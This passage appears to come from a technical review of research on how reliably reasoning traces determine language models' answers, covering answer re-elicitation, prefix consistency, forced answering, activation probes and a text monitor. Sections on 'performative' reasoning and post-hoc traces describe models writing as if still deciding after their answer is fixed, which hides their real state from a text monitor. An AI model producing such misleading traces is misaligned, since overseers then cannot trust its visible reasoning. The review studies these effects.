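They judged each version by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. The score combines several measures of the probability the model assigned to the new answer with whether the two answers agree. The weights come from a logistic regression fitted to responses already marked as correct or incorrect.

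| Information used for the score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New answer after the real trace | 0.834 |
| New answer after the question alone | 0.734 |
| New answer after a shuffled trace | 0.681 |
| Real trace, agreement only | 0.751 |
| Real trace, probability of the new answer only | 0.726 |
| Real trace, probability of the original answer | 0.756 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is correct | 0.783 |

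Adding the real trace to the question raises the score by 0.10, but the question alone accounts for most of the gap between chance and 0.834. Much of what the method detects may be whether the question is easy for the model.

Agreement alone, the only part of this that SCS rewards, reaches 0.751. Its 95% confidence interval (0.729 to 0.772) overlaps the interval for the question alone (0.711 to 0.756). The question-only version has a slight advantage in this comparison because it seems to use the probabilities as well. Yu and colleagues give no figure for agreement alone without the trace, which would be the cleanest comparison.

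Yu and colleagues also checked whether the model was only copying the answer from the trace. About 78% of traces already contained the final answer, in the same form or as an equivalent number. The AUROC was 0.851 for these traces and 0.804 for the rest, so copying does not fully explain the result. However, a trace that never states the answer may still stop one easy step short of it.

The full TrAC score also uses the model's uncertainty at each point of the original trace, which raises the AUROC from 0.834 for the new answer alone to 0.894. The share of the vote won by the leading answer among eight separate traces has an AUROC of 0.878, so the new answer alone predicts errors less well than the vote. The full score is a useful way to find likely errors, and regenerating the answer adds about 2% to the time needed for one response.

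Yu and colleagues do not claim that their test establishes that the answer causally depends on the trace. They note that closing the reasoning section changes the model's behaviour, and that getting the same answer again does not prove that the visible trace caused the original one.

### Incorrect traces that return the same answer

The 24.7% agreement on incorrect traces is weaker support than it appears for the idea that faulty reasoning leads to several answers. The figure is an average over very different models and problems, and other results in the same paper do not fit that idea well.

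For Qwen3-8B on Minerva, a set of technical and scientific problems, Yu and colleagues report an accuracy of 30.7% and an overall agreement of 67.4%. More answers came back unchanged than were correct, so at least some incorrect ones must have come back unchanged too. The smallest possible share follows from assuming that every correct trace returned its answer:

(0.674 − 0.307) / (1 − 0.307) ≈ 0.53

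At least 53% of the incorrect traces therefore returned the same wrong answer. If correct traces agreed at the pooled rate of 87.6%, that share would be 58%. At most 46% of the unchanged answers were correct. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with several temperatures for the original response and the new answer, and the lower bound on the share of incorrect traces that returned the same answer stayed between 48% and 53% throughout.

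Their main results list a different accuracy, 47.8%, for the same model and benchmark, and the paper does not explain the difference. With that accuracy and the same agreement, the lower bound would be 38%, still well above 24.7%.

MATH500 points the same way. In a repeat over three sets of generated responses, agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.647 for Qwen3-8B. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is

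1/2 + (agreement on correct traces − agreement on incorrect traces) / 2

so 0.647 corresponds to a gap of about 29 percentage points. Together with the 71.9% accuracy and 75.3% agreement reported elsewhere in the paper for this model, this gives agreement rates of roughly 84% on correct traces and 54% on incorrect ones. The estimate combines two experiments and is only approximate. The repeats are also much less favourable than the main results. The full re-elicitation score reached 0.791 in the repeats, against 0.946 in the main table.

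Pooling makes the method look better than it usually is. By the same formula, the pooled agreement rates of 87.6% and 24.7% would give an AUROC of 0.81. The reported average over the 30 combinations is 0.751, which corresponds to a typical gap of 50 points instead of 63. Easy problems supply most of the correct responses; GSM8K accounts for about 47% of them but only 8% of the incorrect ones. If models reproduce their answers more reliably on easy problems, whether or not the answers are correct, pooling would widen the gap.

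Unfinished traces could also lower the agreement on incorrect responses. If a model reaches a length limit while reasoning, it gives no final answer and the response counts as wrong. When the experimenters then ask for an answer, the model has to guess, and there is no original answer for the guess to match. The case would count as a disagreement on an incorrect response, even if the reasoning was sound up to the cutoff.

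Yu and colleagues do not state a length limit for the original traces or say how many were unfinished. Traces averaged about 1,800 tokens on GSM8K and 6,400 on OlympiadBench, so a limit would affect the hard problems most. Qwen3.5-9B scored 58.4% on MATH500 and 10.0% on AIME, while the older and smaller Qwen3-4B scored 77.2% and 41.7%. A length limit could explain this gap if the newer model writes longer traces, but a formatting problem could also explain it.

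When Yu and colleagues compared only traces of similar length, the signal still had an average AUROC of 0.737 over 12 combinations of model and benchmark, which is some evidence that length does not fully explain it. Those combinations included neither Qwen3.5-9B nor AIME, so the control does not cover the results that look most suspicious.

Even when every trace is finished, a changed answer doesn't show that the same faulty reasoning can lead to different answers, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, written in the style of students. They hid the final answer and told each model to continue the student's reasoning without correcting it.

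| Model | Returned the student's wrong answer | Gave the correct answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 50.6% | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained for this task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 returned the wrong answer about as rarely as the models in the TrAC experiments did, but it mostly gave the correct answer instead. The two situations differ because Claude Opus 4.6 was working from students' solutions rather than its own and had room to reason further. The models in the TrAC experiments had only 16 tokens, which left little chance to work through a correction, although a long trace may already contain what they needed to make one.

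If all four continuations corrected the error in a faulty trace, SCS would give the trace its full consistency reward, but TrAC would record a disagreement if the original answer was wrong. Yu and colleagues draw only one new answer, so their 24.7% doesn't measure how often incorrect traces would lead to several different answers.

### Unanimous errors and questions outside mathematics

Some wrong answers are also stable across separate traces. Yu and colleagues sampled eight traces for each question. All eight gave the same answer in 7,485 cases, and that answer was wrong in 243 of them (3.2%). These 243 cases are direct counterexamples to the idea that faulty reasoning leads to different answers on different attempts.

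The vote can't rank these responses because they all have a perfect score. The re-elicitation score still separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.839. Yu and colleagues do not report how many of the 243 wrong answers stayed the same when regenerated, so the separation may come more from the probability of the new answer than from whether it matches the original.

The method works less well outside mathematics. Yu and colleagues tried it on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and on questions about dates from BIG-Bench Hard. Even after they fitted the score to these tasks, it did worse than the eight-trace vote in all five combinations that had at least 15 errors.

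| Task | Model | Wrong responses | AUROC, new answer | AUROC, eight-trace vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 97 of 198 | 0.768 | 0.796 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Phi-4-reasoning | 83 of 198 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Ministral-3-14B | 92 of 197 | 0.589 | 0.753 |
| Dates | Qwen3-8B | 22 of 250 | 0.775 | 0.821 |
| Dates | Ministral-3-14B | 31 of 237 | 0.645 | 0.841 |

Yu and colleagues fitted the score to mathematics problems and applied it unchanged to these tasks. It did worse than the best of the other methods transferred in the same way, and they describe the result as negative. Transfer between models was mixed even within mathematics. A score fitted to other models did better on some Qwen3 models but worse on Ministral and Qwen3.5.

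The weak results on GPQA-Diamond are the most relevant to SCS, which also trains on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses at random both times gives the same answer a quarter of the time, whereas two random guesses at a numerical answer would almost never match.

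## Regenerating the last part of the reasoning

Cutting a trace before its end makes the model redo part of its reasoning as well as its answer. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, kept the first 75% of each trace, had the model write the rest again, and compared the new answer with the original. They call agreement between the two prefix consistency and use it to decide which of many sampled answers to trust.

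They tested five open-weight reasoning models on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of expert-level science questions, and on problems from three mathematics competitions (HMMT February 2026, AIME 2025 and Brumo 2025). For each problem they sampled 128 traces, or 64 with Ministral3-14B.

### How often correct and wrong answers return

If a is the original answer and ã is the regenerated one, the two reproduction rates are

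r_C = P(ã = a | a is correct)

r_W = P(ã = a | a is wrong)

A wrong answer counts as reproduced only if the same wrong answer returns. Iwase and colleagues calculated both rates only for problems on which a model had given at least one correct and one wrong answer, then averaged each rate over those problems.

| Model | FrontierScience-Olympiad, r_C / r_W (%) | HMMT 2026 | AIME 2025 | Brumo 2025 |
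|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 / 22.3 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 83.8 / 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 / 14.0 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 39.0 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 / 24.7 | 80.0 / 40.4 | 74.7 / 38.2 | 75.6 / 15.3 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 / 37.5 | 79.3 / 49.6 | 69.5 / 43.2 | 81.2 / 54.7 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 / 26.0 | 74.5 / 32.0 | 77.3 / 26.1 | 76.2 / 24.4 |

Models returned to correct answers more often than to wrong ones in all 20 combinations, which supports the idea behind consistency rewards, but the rates vary a lot. On AIME, GPT-OSS-120B almost always returned to a correct answer, and it also returned to a wrong one 61.7% of the time. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, it failed to return to a correct answer about a third of the time, even when given the first three quarters of the trace that had led to that answer. Nemotron2-9B returned to correct answers on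 those questions less than half the time, and to wrong ones nearly as often.

A reproduction rate therefore means little unless we know which question it came from. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced wrong answers on AIME (61.7%) almost as often as correct answers on FrontierScience (66.0%), so no single cutoff would separate correct from wrong answers on both benchmarks.

Within a benchmark, r_C rises steeply as problems get easier for the model, while r_W changes little. For GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, the fitted curve implies that the odds of a correct answer returning are about 13 times higher on a problem the model solves 80% of the time than on one it solves 20% of the time. Some of this rise would occur even without a trace, because a model that starts again from the question alone returns to a correct answer as often as it solves the problem.

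Some of the apparent instability on FrontierScience-Olympiad probably comes from the grading. Except on AIME, where answers must match exactly, each model judged for itself whether two answers were equivalent. When Iwase and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the answers of four of the models instead, about 9% to 17% of the correctness labels on the science questions changed, mostly because Sonnet recognized more equivalent forms of the same answer. The AUROC values they report imply that this change in grading raises the gap between r_C and r_W from 44 to about 56 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 7 to about 21 for Nemotron2-9B. The gap is still much larger for GPT-OSS-120B, but the original 7 points for Nemotron2-9B is probably too low.

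Agreement between the two answers predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80, typically around 0.7. It beat five other signals, such as the model's token probabilities and its own rating of its answer, in 15 of the 20 combinations. The exceptions were two benchmarks for GPT-OSS-120B and three for Nemotron2-9B. These values are more impressive than they look beside the 0.751 that Yu and colleagues found for agreement after a complete trace, because Iwase and colleagues compared only responses to the same problem, so distinguishing easy problems from hard ones doesn't raise a signal's AUROC.

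### Cutting the trace earlier

For GPT-OSS-20B, Iwase and colleagues also kept only 50% or 25% of the trace.

| Share of trace kept | FrontierScience-Olympiad, r_C / r_W (%) | HMMT 2026 | AIME 2025 | Brumo 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55.4 / 14.0 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 39.0 |
| 50% | 48.1 / 8.6 | 67.8 / 18.1 | 78.6 / 28.6 | 74.8 / 18.3 |
| 25% | 45.0 / 5.9 | 60.2 / 12.3 | 73.0 / 17.1 | 67.6 / 16.5 |

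Keeping 75% of the trace instead of 25% raised r_C by 10 to 18 points and more than doubled r_W on every benchmark.

The results don't include how often the answers would return with no trace, but a range can be calculated for correct answers on AIME. GPT-OSS-20B solved 74.2% of its attempts over the 30 problems, and it had both correct and wrong attempts on 26 of them. Its average on those 26 must lie between 70% and 86%, depending on how many of the other four it always solved. With no trace, correct answers would return at that rate. When only the first quarter of a correct trace was kept, they returned 73.0% of the time. This is near the bottom of the range, so the first quarter may contribute very little. The first three quarters add between 2 and 18 points.

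For wrong answers, the text between the 25% and 75% marks alone added 25 points. On AIME, the text of a trace therefore seems to determine wrong answers more than correct ones, because the model would often have found the correct answer anyway.

The best cut point varied by benchmark. The gap between r_C and r_W was widest at 25% on AIME, at 50% on HMMT and Brumo, and at 75% on FrontierScience-Olympiad. Cutting earlier also uses more tokens. Iwase and colleagues caution that one model is not enough to show how sensitive others are to the choice of cut point.

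### A vote that favours answers that return

Ordinary majority voting counts every sampled answer equally. Iwase and colleagues instead pair each original answer with its regenerated answer. If the two match, that answer gets a weight of 1. If they differ, each gets a weight of 1/2 in the linear version of the method, 1/4 in the quadratic and 1/8 in the cubic. The answer with the largest total weight wins.

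The linear version is a majority vote over all the original and regenerated answers, since an answer that appears twice gets twice the weight of one that appears once. Only the quadratic and cubic versions give repeated answers more than proportional weight.

Iwase and colleagues prove a theorem for questions with only two possible answers. Let p be the model's accuracy on a single attempt. A pair that contains both answers adds the same weight to each, so it has no effect on the result. The vote depends on the pairs that match. A share p·r_C of all pairs contains the correct answer twice, and a share (1 − p)·r_W contains the wrong answer twice. With enough pairs, the correct answer wins if the first share is larger, which means

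p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

Ordinary voting needs p > 1/2. With the FrontierScience-Olympiad rates, the new threshold would be about 0.25 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.45 for Nemotron2-9B.

These thresholds are too optimistic for real questions. When only two answers exist, a wrong answer that doesn't return must turn into the correct one. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B solves a two-answer question 30% of the time and has the rates above. Its regenerated answers would then be correct with probability

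0.3 × 0.66 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.223) ≈ 0.74

Nothing like this happened in the experiments. Regenerated answers were about as accurate as the originals in most of the 20 combinations. The largest difference in average accuracy was a fall from 90% to 77%, for Nemotron3-30B on AIME. If the two sets of answers are equally accurate and only two answers are possible, as many answers must change from correct to wrong as from wrong to correct. The condition in the theorem then holds only when p is above 1/2, and the weighted vote has no advantage over an ordinary vote.

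The advantage appears when wrong answers can change into other wrong answers. Suppose 30% of original answers are correct, 35% share one mistake, and the rest are scattered. Ordinary voting chooses the mistake. If regeneration reproduces the correct answer 66% of the time and the common mistake 22.3% of the time, about 20% of pairs contain the correct answer twice and 8% contain the mistake twice. The cubic vote then chooses the correct answer, even if regeneration makes no answer more likely overall.

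Iwase and colleagues also prove that, for any number of possible answers, the weighted vote settles on the correct answer if that answer has more matching pairs than any wrong answer and appears most often in total. The condition on matching pairs held for all 23 AIME problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved only some of the time. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, it held for 64% of such problems with GPT-OSS-120B and 36% with Nemotron2-9B.

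### Token savings and failures

Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed to get 99% of the improvement that ordinary voting eventually achieves over a single answer. The cubic vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting, and 21 times fewer in the best case.

The cubic vote saves the most tokens when the target is close to the final accuracy. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, GPT-OSS-120B solved 33.8% of questions with one attempt and 50.0% with ordinary voting. Ordinary voting needed 107,000 tokens per question to get 90% of that improvement and 2.5 million to get 99%. The cubic vote needed about half as many tokens to reach the 90% target and about a twentieth as many to reach the 99% target, which is only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy higher.

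At a fixed budget of one million tokens per question, the gains on the science questions were small:

| Model | Ordinary voting (%) | Cubic vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.3 | 53.7 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Ministral3-14B | 14.1 | 17.4 |

Regeneration failed most clearly with Nemotron2-9B. The model's wrong answers returned almost as often as its correct ones, so agreement did little to help the vote distinguish between them, and regeneration used tokens that could have gone to new attempts.

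The method also fails when ordinary voting leaves little room for improvement. Nemotron3-30B solved 90.2% of AIME problems with one attempt and 96.7% with voting, and the weighted vote needed more tokens than ordinary voting to reach that accuracy. A simpler method, which stops sampling once one answer is clearly ahead, needed about a fifth as many. Users also cannot apply prefix consistency to many commercial models, because the developers hide the trace or do not let users resume from part of it.

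### Taking the most frequent answer across one trace

*Beyond the Last Answer* cuts a single trace at many points, whereas Iwase and colleagues cut each of many traces once. The model writes a trace at temperature 0, and a program splits it wherever a word such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" suggests a change of direction. The model then resumes from the end of each piece and continues to an answer. The method returns the most frequent of these answers instead of the original trace's final answer.

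Across seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this usually matched or improved accuracy. The largest gains were 13.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 10.0 on AIME 2025, or four and three more problems solved out of 30. Accuracy fell twice, by two problems and by one. The paper also reports that the most frequent answer was never wrong when the original answer was correct, but accuracy can't fall unless that happens at least once.

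The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The method uses many responses per problem, while the baseline uses one. It also allows up to 8,192 new tokens each time the model resumes, so a continuation from a late point could reach an answer even if the original trace had run out of tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra length rather than from agreement among the answers.

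When Iwase and colleagues gave this method and ordinary majority voting the same budget of one million tokens with GPT-OSS-20B, the method's advantage mostly disappeared. It scored 77.8% on HMMT, against 77.5% for majority voting, 51.8% against 52.3% on FrontierScience-Olympiad, and 88.6% against 89.6% on AIME 2025.

*Beyond the Last Answer* also uses entropy to measure how much the answers from different cut points vary. Entropy was lower on average for problems that the model answered correctly, so scattered answers are a useful sign that the model may be wrong. Much of this difference may reflect the difficulty of the problems, because a continuation from an early cut is almost a new attempt, and new attempts at an easy problem tend to agree.

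### The chance of a correct finish along a trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, followed individual traces more closely. At each cut, they had the model finish the trace 128 times and recorded the share of correct answers. This share estimates what they call the potential of the partial trace, which is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from that point. If the original trace ended correctly, this is also the probability that the model will reach its original answer again.

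They prove that this probability can't fall on average from one token to the next, as long as the average covers only traces that end correctly. For example, suppose that half of all traces end correctly, and that the next token is X in 80% of the successful traces and 40% of the others. After X, the chance of success is 67%. After any other token it is 25%. Over all traces the average is still 50%, but over the successful ones it is

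0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.58

The rise comes from selecting successful traces, so it would occur even if the reasoning were useless filler that happened to differ between successful and unsuccessful traces. Much the same applies to traces that end in a particular wrong answer. We should therefore expect both r_C and r_W to rise as the model keeps more of the trace, so only the size and location of the rise are informative.

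Individual traces are much less orderly than the average. Bachmann and colleagues divided each trace into 20 pieces and examined correct responses to AIME 2024 problems that the model did not always solve. They counted how many traces had each of these features:

| Model | No step down of more than 10 points | A fall of at least 30 points | A jump of at least 40 points in one step | Chance of success below 5% just before the end |
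|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

For every model, fewer than half of the traces rose without a noticeable drop. That count may overstate how erratic the traces were. When the true probability stays at 50%, two estimates from 128 samples each will show a drop of more than 10 points about 5% of the time. Over 19 steps, that is about one false drop per trace. Sampling noise is much less likely to explain the jumps of 40 points.

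In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the smallest possible radius for a shape containing a box. Its chance of success fell sharply when it tried an inequality that could not give the exact minimum. The chance recovered when the model noticed that two of the sides could be equal, and again when it solved the resulting cubic equation. The final jump came from simple arithmetic that the model often got wrong, which shows that the steps that are hard for a model are not always the ones that look hard to a person.

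Late jumps in the chance of success are the most important pattern for anyone using agreement to measure reasoning. Some come from guesses. In one trace by Qwen3-0.6B, the chance of success stayed near zero through a long stretch of reasoning until the model wrote the correct answer, 80, while stating in the trace that it had not derived it. Resuming from 75% of that trace would rarely give 80 again, so a test based on agreement would correctly give the answer a low score. But a sound trace can also have its hardest step near the end. In another example, the model had solved a pair of equations for one unknown and only had to substitute the value to find the other, yet it usually failed from that point. The same test would give that correct partial solution a low score. Either kind of trace could produce a low r_C on hard questions, and the reproduction rate alone can't distinguish them.

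Wrong answers can also become stable early. For a few AIME problems, Bachmann and colleagues plotted how often continuations returned to a trace's own answer, and found similar curves for correct and wrong answers. This does not contradict the gap Iwase and colleagues measured. A few examples are weak evidence about averages, and a model can almost always return to its wrong answer on some problems even if r_W is well below r_C overall.

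The text of a partial trace can also help a model that did not write it. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening parts of traces by Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 problems. With as little as 20% of a trace, Qwen3-0.6B solved problems it had not solved alone. It gained more from the traces by Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, but those by GPT-OSS-20B also helped. At least some of the useful information is therefore in the text and not in habits specific to one model.

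## Forcing an answer at every step

Forcing the model to answer after every sentence of its trace can show when its answer stops changing. Regenerating part of the trace shows whether the model reaches the same answer again, but not when it first had that answer.

### Answer sequences and the last switch

For a trace of n sentences, Datta and colleagues recorded n + 1 forced answers, from A₀ (given after the question alone) to Aₙ (given after the full trace). They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B on answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with single-token answers, choosing a software tool from a list, and writing a search query.

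The last answer switch is the last place where two neighbouring answers differ. A brief flip is a departure from an answer that lasts at most three sentences before the same answer returns. Suppose a ten-sentence trace gives these answers:

C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D, D, D

The answer changes three times. It flips briefly to B, and the last change is from C to D at sentence five. Stopping there would have returned the same answer without sentences six to ten.

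One late change of answer can hide a long stable stretch. If the answer after sentence nine had been C, the last switch would have come at sentence ten, the final sentence. Datta and colleagues therefore also report smoothed sequences, in which a new answer counts only after it has appeared several times in a row. If it must appear three times, both versions of the example have a single switch, at sentence seven. But smoothing also deletes a real change in the last two sentences, where a long calculation may first produce its result.

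For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Task | No switch, raw | No switch, smoothed | Switches per trace, raw / smoothed | Tokens after last switch, raw / smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 / 867 |
| Mathematics | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 / 107 |
| Tool choice | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 / 856 |

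In summary, Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries and that an average of 760 tokens followed the last switch. Both figures fit the smoothed sequences better than the raw ones. When tasks are weighted by their number of questions, the answer changed in 31% of smoothed sequences and 37% of raw ones. The unweighted average across the four tasks is 756 tokens for the smoothed sequences and 549 for the raw ones. The token counts seem to cover only traces with at least one switch. If they included traces without a switch, nearly all the text in the tool-choice traces would count as following the last switch, but the reported share is 41%.

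The average combines tasks with very different results. Depending on the model, 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions showed no raw switch, compared with 87% to 99% of tool choices and 8% to 31% of mathematics problems. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with no trace, its accuracy fell by 14.6% on multiple choice and by 60.3% on mathematics. Garcia likewise found that fewer than 4% of correct answers were available after the first reasoning step.

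A trace can change the probability of an answer even when the sequence of forced answers shows no switch. For multiple choice, Datta and colleagues record only the most likely option. If a trace raises the probability of B from 55% to 97%, as in the report's first example, the sequence is still B throughout. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports this pattern in a model that predicts future events. The answer forced before any reasoning matched the model's usual answer on 67% of questions. On about two-thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the candidate that was already ahead. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

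### Stopping once the answer is stable

If the text after the last switch changes nothing, a system could save computation by stopping there, but nobody can know at the time which switch is the last. Datta and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) to estimate whether the current forced answer will match the final one. The system stops when the estimate passes a threshold.

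For Qwen3-4B, one probe trained on all four tasks saved 533 tokens per multiple-choice question with a 2.0% drop in accuracy, and 502 tokens per mathematics problem with a 1.3% drop. The paper summarizes these results as saving about 500 tokens with a 2% drop in accuracy.

For comparison, stopping at random points on multiple choice saved 513 tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.5%, so a large part of the saving there doesn't require knowing when the answer is stable. On mathematics, random stopping saved 952 tokens but lowered accuracy by 21.8%, while the probe saved 861 tokens and lowered it by 7.7%. The probe is therefore most useful on mathematics, where the trace contributes most.

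Saving more tokens on mathematics lowers accuracy considerably. The paper's main text reports a drop of roughly 4% when the shared probe saves 1,000 tokens, but its detailed results list a drop of 19.2% at 1,048 tokens. A probe trained only on mathematics did better, with a drop of 9.0% at 1,064 tokens.

### Forced answers, probes and a text monitor

A reader who sees only the text may learn the answer much later than forced answering can extract it. To measure this delay, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace:

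- **Forced answering.** They closed the trace and compared the probabilities of the four answer options.
- **A probe on activations.** They trained a classifier on partial traces of random length to predict the option that the model eventually chose. The classifier learns which tokens' activations to weight most, and it adds no text to the trace.
- **A text monitor.** Gemini 2.5 Flash received the question and the partial trace, and predicted which option the other model would choose. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

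All three count as accurate when they match the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the broad knowledge test MMLU.

The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer on MMLU with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over every position in the trace. A simpler probe that used one token's activations at a time had 31.9% accuracy. A probe with the same design as the best one, but trained on random labels, had 28.2% accuracy, close to the 25% expected by chance. The probe trained on MMLU had 67.8% accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the GPQA-Diamond figure was 50.7%.

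These accuracies changed along the trace in sharply different ways on the two benchmarks. On MMLU, forced answering and the probe were accurate from the start, while the monitor began far behind and caught up as the model wrote more. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began much lower and rose gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose. A difference near zero between the monitor and another method means that the answer became apparent in the text about as quickly as the other method could recover it.

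| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call the MMLU traces largely performative, meaning the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding, and the GPQA traces more genuine. The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and about half as large for GPT-OSS-120B. The monitor was told to answer "N/A" when in doubt, while the other methods always have to choose an option, which probably widens the gap between the monitor and those methods. But the instruction was the same on both benchmarks, so it is unlikely to explain why the results differ between MMLU and GPQA.

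The gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond supports the view that reasoning helps determine the answer there, but it is an average over different questions. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's GPQA traces, at least one of the probe and the forced answer already matched the final answer on about 60% of questions, compared with 44% expected from two independent blind guesses. In a smaller experiment by Datta and colleagues, for 35.5% of GPQA-Diamond questions, the answer never switched. Some answers were therefore probably available from the beginning, while others appeared only during the trace.

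Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, the best probe's average accuracy rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. Lanham and colleagues had also found that a smaller model depended more on its reasoning.

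Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, argue that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. They forced an answer after each sentence and located the largest single rise in the model's confidence. For Gemma 4 26B, this came after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the benchmark, and for GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. However, they discarded the traces for every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removes the easy questions that account for much of the MMLU result, so the two papers' results conflict less than they appear to.

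The averages cover different kinds of traces, such as these two from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed above 90% throughout. In the other trace, the model had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer.

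Text that expresses doubt sometimes reflects real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues did not find a consistent relation between the timing of these steps and changes in the probe's prediction.

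They also used the probe to stop traces early and took its prediction as the answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy and saved 68% of its tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Even where the trace contributes to the answer, much of it may come after the answer is available.

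### Agreement when the trace did not produce the answer

A model that is certain of its answer before it writes anything, and stays certain, will reproduce that answer 100% of the time at every cut, even though the trace did not affect its choice. The 215 MMLU traces in which the probe showed confidence throughout are close to this case, and only the control at t = 0 can distinguish them from traces that led the model to its answer.

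Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four yes-or-no tasks and trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. On the tasks about anachronisms, social norms and sports, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped accuracy most, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Replacing the trace with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations across all four tasks.

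Settling on an answer early does not make it more likely to be correct. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced an answer every 2,048 tokens on two sets of problems. In traces that ended correctly, 65% and 67% of the reasoning came after the answer stopped changing, compared with 59% on both sets in traces that ended in a wrong answer. Datta and colleagues also tested Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Accuracy was 5.2%, yet the answer never changed on 39.2% of questions. Even if every correct answer were among the unchanged ones, 87% of the unchanged answers would be wrong.

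This affects the consistency reward in Self-Consistency Sampling. If the answer is settled before the trace in every rollout of a question, all the rollouts receive the same consistency reward and the model learns nothing from it. The reward can do harm when the model begins with a wrong answer and only some rollouts correct it. In the Python example, continuations from a cut before step 38 would sometimes miss the correction and return the earlier answer. A rollout that kept the wrong answer throughout would have more consistent continuations, so it could earn a higher consistency reward. The outcome reward counteracts this to a degree that depends on the weights of the two rewards.

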